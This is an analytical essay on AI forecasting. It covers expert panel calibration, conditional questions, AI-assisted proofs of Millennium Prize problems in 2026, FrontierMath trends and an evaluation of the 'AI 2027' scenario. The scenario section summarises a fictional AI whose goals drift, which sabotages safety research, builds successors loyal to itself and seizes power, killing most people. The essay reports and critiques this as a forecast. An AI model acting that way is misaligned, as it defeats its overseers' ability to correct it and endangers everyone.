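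The volunteers also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push the issue up the national agenda within a year. Epoch AI suspects that many chose a small round number. People who spend much of the day thinking about AI may also overestimate how much others think about it.

About a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time on RE-Bench and 70% on Cybench. The average over the seven questions with ranges was 77%, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. People had several years of benchmark scores to learn from but little data on how fast AI revenue could grow, and they did not widen their revenue ranges enough to account for this.

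Four further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in a given area. Three resolved "yes", after median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because it depended on OpenAI's own risk categories, and OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

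### Conditional questions

When forecasters disagree, it helps to know what they disagree about. Murphy and colleagues began by separating disagreement from uncertainty. They turned each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and pooled these into one. The variance of the pooled distribution, which measures its spread, is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecaster's distribution + variance between the forecasters' means

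For the share of work hours that AI would assist in 2030, the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The experts' individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between them for 47%. If the experts had all agreed on the central forecast but been just as unsure of it, the standard deviation would still have been about 16 points. Across all such questions in the first three waves, the split was roughly even.

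This shows how much people disagree but not why. Two economists who predict different growth rates may have different expectations of AI, or the same expectations of AI and different views of how it affects an economy. A conditional question separates these by asking for growth on the assumption that AI progress follows a stated course. Suppose that three economists forecast annual growth in this way:

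| Economist | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Dan | 60% | 6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Eva | 60% | 2.5% | 2% | 2.3% |

Cleo and Eva agree in their overall forecasts, but they differ from Dan for different reasons. Cleo shares Dan's view of economics and disagrees only about AI. Eva agrees with Dan about AI but doubts that it will do much for growth, perhaps because she expects slow adoption or bottlenecks in work that AI cannot do. Rapid progress on benchmarks should bring Cleo round to Dan's forecast but would give Eva no reason to change hers. Settling the disagreement between Dan and Eva would take evidence such as productivity in industries that already use AI heavily.

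A 2026 survey of economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public used conditional questions about AI's economic effects for this purpose. It also divided the total variance of the forecasts into its sources. For policy, the distinction matters more than the headline growth rate. A government that faces Cleo's kind of doubt should track AI capabilities and be ready to act when they improve. If Eva is right, the same improvements call for much less economic preparation.

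Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones, because only one of the conditions can come true. If AI progress turns out to be slow, nobody will learn which forecasts about the effects of rapid progress were right. The condition also needs its own rule for deciding whether it has been met. If "rapid" means whatever a panel later votes for, economists who imagine different technologies when they read the word will appear to disagree about economics.

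## Mathematics in 2026: an event that came sooner than most forecasters expected

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's second survey asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven hard questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. By then mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a second in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis.

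### The forecasts

The latest date was about 2054, the median Todd reports from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems.

LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Assistance counts if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The answer is "yes" only if the Clay institute also reports that a problem has been solved. Murphy and colleagues report median expert forecasts of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

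The reference to the Clay institute makes a "yes" for 2027 much harder, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute accepts a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. A "yes" for 2027 would therefore have needed a published solution by the end of 2025. Mayland put the probability at 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median expert.

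Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, the first of LEAP's three dates, so this was probably an answer to the same question.

Forecasting sites had their own versions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also required the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Fewer than 20 people answered, and their median forecast was in 2035. Traders in the play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* were more optimistic in 2025.

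| Forecaster | Required event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major unsolved problem | About 2054 (median) |
| Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem independently and a journal publishes the proof | 2035 (median), about 27% before 2030 |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists, and the Clay institute confirms it | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
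| Mayland | Same as LEAP | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | Probably same as LEAP | 7% by December 2027 |
| Play-money market, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 55% in 2025–2029 |

A few prominent people also expected fast progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested it was the one about fluids. Another company solved that problem first, close to the date Hassabis had suggested. Mayland says Hassabis's remark influenced the forecast more than anything else. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

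### The results of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The prize question is, roughly, whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite.

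On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI began trying an unreleased model on all those still open. A group of about 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes 88 hours after the first agents started. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

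The agents built on important human work, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, which the prize rules exclude, so the missing step was to make the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also using AI to pursue this approach, and they announced closely related results hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's drafts. OpenAI says that its staff and agents never saw the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products improved its models.

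On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

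The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof-checking programs. Nobody has a version that people can read. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

LEAP's question for 2027 should still resolve "no", because the two-year wait, counted from September 2026, ends in September 2028. Even a panelist who had foreseen everything that happened in autumn 2026 should therefore have given it a probability close to 0%. A "yes" for 2030 requires a qualifying publication by the end of 2028. The Navier–Stokes proof has an ordinary write-up and could meet that deadline, but a journal may not know how to handle 17 million lines of code.

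### FrontierMath

The measured trend most relevant to these forecasts was performance on FrontierMath, a benchmark that Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced for Epoch AI in November 2024. It contains hundreds of new problems that take specialists hours or days to solve, and the people who set them already know the answers.

| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% |
| December 2024 | 24% (reported for OpenAI's o3) |
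| Summer 2025 | 19% (the baseline LEAP gave its panelists) |
| December 2025 | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 94% |

The score passed 32%, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, a year early, and by September 2026 it had almost reached Todd's forecast for 2030. LEAP's median expert predicted 75% by 2030, and its median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then.

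Traders did better again. In 2025, traders in the market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 41%, higher than for any other year, and the chance of it happening by the end of 2026 at about 57%.

Forecasters in the summer of 2025 had a confusing record to work with. The score had jumped in a single month and then seemed to stall, since LEAP's baseline was below the figure reported for o3. Todd's 32% fits a belief that the stall would mostly continue. It was lower than even a straight line from 2% in November 2024 through 19% in June 2025, which would reach about 63% by the end of 2026.

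### Straight lines and logits

A straight line is still a poor way to extrapolate percentages, especially from low scores. Suppose that a new benchmark's best score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A straight line adds two points every year and reaches 94% after another 45 years. The usual alternative is to extrapolate the logit,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. The expression in brackets is the odds of success, so a steady rise in the logit multiplies the odds by the same factor each year. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24. If they keep growing at that rate, the score reaches 94% in a little over eight more years.

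| Year | Straight line | Straight line on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 7 | 16% | 75% |
| 9 | 20% | 93% |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first two years, when people make forecasts about a new benchmark. On the logit scale, doubling the odds roughly doubles a low success rate and roughly halves a low failure rate, so going from 90% to 95% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%.

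There is a good reason to expect the logit to be the straighter of the two. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index rearranges to

logit(score) = a(C − D)

If a model's capability C rises steadily while the benchmark's difficulty D and steepness a stay fixed, the logit rises in a straight line and the percentage follows an S-shaped curve.

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have tried both methods on FrontierMath. These are the predictions for the end of September 2026, when the true figure was at least 94%:

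| Starting point | Straight line | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in November 2024 | 66% | 87% |
| 19% in June 2025 | 73% | 77% |

The logit forecast is closer in both rows but still too low. The logit rose by about 0.25 a month from November 2024 to the end of 2025 and by about 0.35 a month afterwards, so progress sped up even on this scale.

Logits magnify noise in very low scores. On a test of 300 problems, the difference between 1% and 2% is only three problems, but on the logit scale it is 0.7, or nearly three months of progress at the 2025 rate. The logit line also continues towards 100%, even though a perfect model would score only about 95% on a test with 5% faulty answers.

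### Known answers and new proofs

Even a perfect forecast of progress on FrontierMath would not have shown when a Millennium problem would be solved. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That was reasonable, because whoever writes a FrontierMath problem knows that existing methods can solve it, while a Millennium problem may need a method that nobody has thought of.

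Much of the evidence from early 2026 supported this. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, the mathematician Daniel Litt described models' ideas about deep open problems as almost always nonsense. In April, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Epoch had launched a separate benchmark of unsolved research problems because it was hard to tell how much AI's first solutions to open problems meant. As of August, AI had solved no problems in that benchmark's two hardest categories, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's Astra model had also failed on the Millennium problems, though Brown thought more computing power might change that.

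But AI's results on unsolved problems were also forming a trend. Fortune (2026) traces it from mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in July Alpöge announced that Claude had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials. Cotra had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that by the summer this forecast seemed to have failed, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

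Nobody could say how many steps separated the Erdős conjecture from Navier–Stokes, so this second trend supported a higher probability but not a date. Scores for single models also did not reflect how much a company might spend on one problem. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars, far more than anyone would spend on an ordinary benchmark question.

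The objection about known answers is therefore a better defense of some forecasts than of others. In the summer of 2025, a 20% chance by 2030 was defensible, but the median of 2054 was not, because it required confidence that the gap would last for decades. FrontierMath could not support that confidence or a forecast of 2026. By August 2026, anyone still putting the chance for the following year below 10% was ignoring three months of results on problems without known answers.

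The event was a wild card for the typical researcher in the 2024 survey and for Todd, but traders had thought it likely, giving a 55% chance that it would happen in 2025–2029. So far, the Navier–Stokes result matters more as evidence of what AI can do than for its applications. It has no immediate practical use, because real fluids are made of molecules and never reach infinite speed.

### Finding such events in advance

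A forecaster looking for the next event of this kind could start by asking specialists which problems are one step from a solution. Benchmark scores did not show that Navier–Stokes was easier to reach than the other Millennium problems. People who followed fluid equations knew that by 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained infinite speeds with a rough force.

It also helps to look for well-placed people who disagree with the consensus, as Mayland looked to Hassabis. Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, so their statements need discounting. Mayland discounted Hassabis's statements, but they still led to a forecast for 2030 twice as high as the median expert's.

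Mayland also used a "pre-mortem", imagining that the forecast had failed and working out the most likely reason. Perhaps these problems are very hard for people but less so for a machine with enormous computing power, or perhaps Mayland had believed too much hype. Mayland thought the first was more likely because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI would not get worse.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observable events will trigger a reassessment. They advise both extending trends and monitoring for sudden breaks. An obvious trigger would have been any score reached a year earlier than forecast. Scores on FrontierMath passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 in December 2025, nine months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The Erdős result in May would have been another trigger.

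For an event given less than 10%, the forecaster should write down the exact wording, the resolution rule and the main reason for the low number. Mayland and a sceptic could both give 2%, but Mayland's figure came from the Clay institute's two-year wait and the sceptic's from doubts about AI. The autumn's results count heavily against the sceptic's reason but not at all against Mayland's. The forecaster should also record a separate probability for the event itself, whatever the official rule, and write small probabilities in two formats, such as 7% and 1 in 14. People can give very different answers in the two formats, as the extinction question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* showed.

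### Judging a 7% forecast afterwards

Todd calls the 7% "woefully off". If it was an answer to LEAP's question, and the question resolves "no" as expected, its Brier score will be 0.07², or about 0.005, which is nearly perfect. Someone who gave 90% because they foresaw the proof will score 0.81. If we score the event itself instead, Todd gets 0.86 and the other forecaster gets 0.01.

Even on that second reading, one event cannot show that 7% was the wrong number. Events with a true probability of 7% happen about one time in 14, so a forecaster who makes many such forecasts should expect some of those events to happen. The event can still change how much we trust one forecaster relative to another. Suppose one gave 7% and another 30%, and we trusted them equally beforehand. The event was 30/7, or about 4.3, times as probable on the second forecaster's view, so afterwards we should be about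 81% confident in that forecaster. That leaves about a 19% chance that the first forecaster was right and an unlikely event happened.

We learn much less when an unlikely event fails to happen than when it happens. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus forecasters whether this would happen before July 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and no AI system solved one. That outcome favors a 1% forecast over a 5% forecast by a ratio of only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, whereas a solution would have favored the 5% forecast by five to one. It takes about 39 independent non-events to balance one such event, so a long run of 1% forecasts for events that didn't happen is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

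A better test is to collect many forecasts that gave the same probability. If 50 independent events are each given a 7% chance, about three or four should happen. If eight or more did, the forecasts would very probably be too low, because the chance of that many is only about 2% when 7% is right. Forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together, though, so the 50 events need to come from different subjects or different years.

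Few forecasters have a record that long. For its study of Metaculus forecasts about AI, Open Philanthropy (2023) had 69 clearly resolved questions across all levels of probability. An earlier analysis it cites used 64 questions and found only weak, inconclusive evidence of bias.

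## AI 2027: a detailed scenario offered as a forecast

Forecasters can build a testable record faster by publishing many dated predictions at once. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this through a story that follows AI from mid-2025 onwards and gives figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project released it on 3 April 2025, several months before the AI Futures Model. The team said its goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge the story as a forecast rather than a planning scenario.

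### Writing the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated AI that writes out its reasoning, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These predictions are some evidence of forecasting skill, although the team chose which successes to mention and says the earlier scenario also got many things wrong.

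Eli Lifland wrote a first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024. The team worked forwards in time, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that version and repeated the process. Working in this order makes it harder to pick an ending first and invent a path to it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. After finishing the first ending, they wrote a second, more hopeful one that branches from roughly the same starting point.

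*AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolations, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours simulating the arrival of AGI. The exercises start in April 2027 of the story, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes this as the last point in the scenario that feels close to a "robust prediction". Most exercises have ended with superintelligence, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. The second half of the story is therefore one of many continuations that informed people found plausible.

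The team also published research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the computing forecast came early and went almost directly into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the main events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mostly explain the team's reasoning. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

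### The course of the story

A fictional company called OpenBrain leads the race to build AI. Its agents are clumsy in 2025, but by early 2026 they make progress in AI software 50% faster. In early 2027 they come close to automating coding, and China steals the leading model. AI research then accelerates until, about a year after coding is automated, AI is far better than people at every cognitive task. By then its goals have drifted from those its makers intended. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, which the team considered more likely, the committee decides to continue. The AI builds successors loyal to itself, takes over the economy through robots, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the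 "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which turns out to work.

### The most likely year and the median

The title misled many people about when the team expected the scenario's events to happen. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began but had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave two reasons for keeping the date: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested there that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

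Few readers seem to have noticed that 2027 was a mode, not a median. In January 2026, after the team published new forecasts, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date for AI disaster. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Both forecasts did move later, but measuring from 2027 makes Kokotajlo's delay look a year longer than it was. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It had added a note about them to the scenario's opening page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

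### The case for concreteness

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the project to US military games about a war over Taiwan. Playing such a game makes people notice questions they had missed, even though nobody expects a war to follow it. Lifland told AXRP that people often say there will be "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. A reader who disagrees with a detailed story can point to the exact step that seems wrong.

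The team found a hidden assumption of its own while writing the hopeful ending. It tried to write a version in which things go well even if making AI safe takes longer than a two- or three-month slowdown. According to Lifland, the team could not make the necessary geopolitics seem realistic, so in the published ending humanity gets lucky. Writing the scenario made the team consider how long rival countries would wait, a question that an essay recommending "slowing down until AI is safe" could have left out.

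Lifland also described a difficulty with concrete scenarios, which is that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step produces a future that is too normal. Such a story would never include a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though the event is more likely than not to happen at least once in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should have had more surprises, though each one would have given critics another unlikely detail to attack.

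### Grading the first year

The other advantage of concrete predictions is that people can check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did so on 12 February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means that it is moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means half as fast. Overall, the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

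| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark prediction was the clearest failure. The team had predicted that the best score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points, and even at the end of the year it was below 85%. The descriptive passages were more accurate. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while coding agents changed how programmers work. The AI Futures Project conceded that some of its correct statements had been easy because they were already true when it published them.

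The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably prefer the lower figures because they see computing power as a less central sign of progress than what AI can do.

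In July 2026 they added a note that the pace was more like 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, so the August range and the original 65% are based on different sets of predictions. They judged the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the mid-2026 section. The largest error was in how much the public would care about AI.

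Two of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 can already be roughly checked. In the story, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion with five months of the year left. The scenario's pace also implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR's older task suite cannot measure horizons that long. If Naam's converted figure of 26.7 hours for 1 September keeps doubling at METR's latest rate, the horizon would be about 58 hours at the end of December, a little under four months behind the story.

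Naam thinks this kind of comparison is misleading and calculates that the scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times as long as the one OpenAI finds on its own employees' tasks, and 114 times as long as Google's. The earlier doubts about Naam's ratios also apply to these.

### What a pace implies

If real events unfold at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed, the time from publication to any event is the scenario's time divided by that fraction. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would run from about 32 months (21/0.65) to about 51 months (33/0.65) after publication.

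| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

A slower pace delays later events more than earlier ones and lengthens the takeoff, from 12 months to about 18 at a pace of 65%. Even the February figure therefore implies that the takeoff would start only 11 months later than in the scenario.

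The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment they got mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead. But AI could also speed up its own development, and METR's November report on Anthropic suggested it was already doing so.

An average pace can also hide errors in opposite directions. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant cited a pace of 80% for the leading company's finances. Another replied that this figure averaged two predictions, one for revenue and one for valuation, and that valuation had been moving at only 44%. That implies a pace of about 116% for revenue.

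This matters most when an event has several prerequisites. Suppose that a takeoff requires enough chips, enough money and AI that is good at research, and that the scenario places all three 24 months after publication. If chips arrive at 100% of the predicted pace, money at 120% and research ability at 35%, the average pace is 85%, which suggests a takeoff after 28 months. But the research ability would take 69 months to arrive, and the takeoff could not happen before then.

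In *AI 2027*, AI's contribution to AI research causes the takeoff. In February this contribution was well behind schedule, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In August this measure still had a much lower pace than the others. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. Part of the change is real progress, but a swing from far behind to well ahead within three months also shows that nobody measures this quantity well. The average across measures doesn't show how much the scenario depends on it.

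### Plausible steps, improbable story

A scenario is never more likely than its least likely step, and it is usually much less likely. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the first figure is Alexander's one in five, the last is the middle of a range that Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast, and the rest are invented.

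| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is at least as fast as in the story | 20% | 20% |
| China steals a leading model | 60% | 12% |
| Automated coding leads to superintelligence in about a year | 50% | 6% |
| The AI's goals differ from its makers' | 60% | 3.6% |
| The committee votes to keep racing | 60% | 2.2% |
| The AI has the particular goals described in the story | 15% | 0.3% |

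Someone could give most of these steps at least a 50% chance and still have to give the whole sequence about a 1 in 300 chance. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed account to be more likely than one of its parts. This mistake is easy to make with a story because each detail makes the next seem natural.

Lifland does not dispute the arithmetic. The team tried to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely. Even a correct account of the next five years would look wildly improbable if written in advance. It is more useful to ask which broader claims still hold without the details. An AI takeover does not require a stolen model or a biological weapon, and Lifland thinks that once everyone relies on AI with the wrong goals, almost any course of events ends in takeover. The probability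 of takeover is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could happen, so it could be far higher than 0.3%. But a detailed account of one of those ways cannot show how much higher, and it does not support the conclusion that "this will probably happen."

AI 2027 was meant partly to be vivid. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. A story can legitimately change someone's mind by showing how something could happen. For example, a reader who thought AI could never take over because it has no body may learn from the scenario how it could acquire factories and robots. That reader can name the step that changed their view, whereas simply finding the ending frightening gives a reader no new information about how likely it is. The team hoped that having two endings would keep readers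 from thinking it was more confident than it was. The endings help convey uncertainty about the outcome, but not about the date, because both follow the same fast takeoff.

### The timelines model

One of the supplements was a quantitative model of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which argued that the model's structure had little support in either theory or data.

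The main target was the "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave 40% to 45% of their probability. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours), which was Lifland's central estimate, a curve starting at 15 minutes gets there in 37 months, after about 16.3 doublings. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead requires another 36 doublings but delays the result by only eight months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those extra doublings would add more than 13 years.

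The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, objects that this test changes the horizon but holds the doubling time fixed. If doublings get easier as AI improves, AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it does not show that each doubling is 10% easier than the last, and the forecasters admit that their thinking on this was underdeveloped when they published the model. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. That argument does not establish whether the bend comes at a horizon of hours or of years.

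titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied an absurd past. In the model, AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by about 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Projected back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. The cause was a coding error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program took the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. The forecasters had meant to average only the excess over 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. The program had therefore greatly exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

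Correcting this error alone moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median from this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 under its scheme to reward people who found mistakes.

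The model could not have established 2027 as the date, because a check of its code could move its median by 27 months. But the team had not relied on it completely. Even before the corrections, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, because Lifland expected the model to contain unknown errors and gave weight to other evidence. The corrected model's median was close to Lifland's.

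titotal's broader point was that the data could not choose between very different futures. METR had published horizons for only 11 models, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them. They gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique. Later events have narrowed the range. The two fastest curves, one of them based on the team's own model, had the 80% horizon reaching a month and a half of work by mid-2026, but METR's figure in May was about three hours. Another of the six simply extended METR's seven-month doubling time, and that proved too slow. The futures that still fit lie between these extremes.

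The two sides disagree most about what to do with a weak model. titotal had seen people base life decisions on this one and thought they should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. *Response to titotal’s critique* agrees about robust plans but argues that nobody can avoid having a view. Someone who goes to law school is betting that AI will not make the degree worthless within a few years, whether or not they have put a number on it. In the forecasters' words, "the alternative to modeling is vibes". They are right that refusing to forecast doesn't remove the bet, but 300 lines of code and a page of charts can make people mistake a guess for a measurement, which is less likely when the guess is presented as one. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

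### The wrongly drawn curve

The website also showed a chart of METR's time horizons with a curve rising steeply into 2027. Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo posted a version in which new AI models seemed to be following it. titotal discovered that the timelines model had not produced this curve. According to the chart's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the timelines model used 10%. The first version of the chart also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when METR's figure was 15, and left out the two oldest AI models, which fitted the curve badly.

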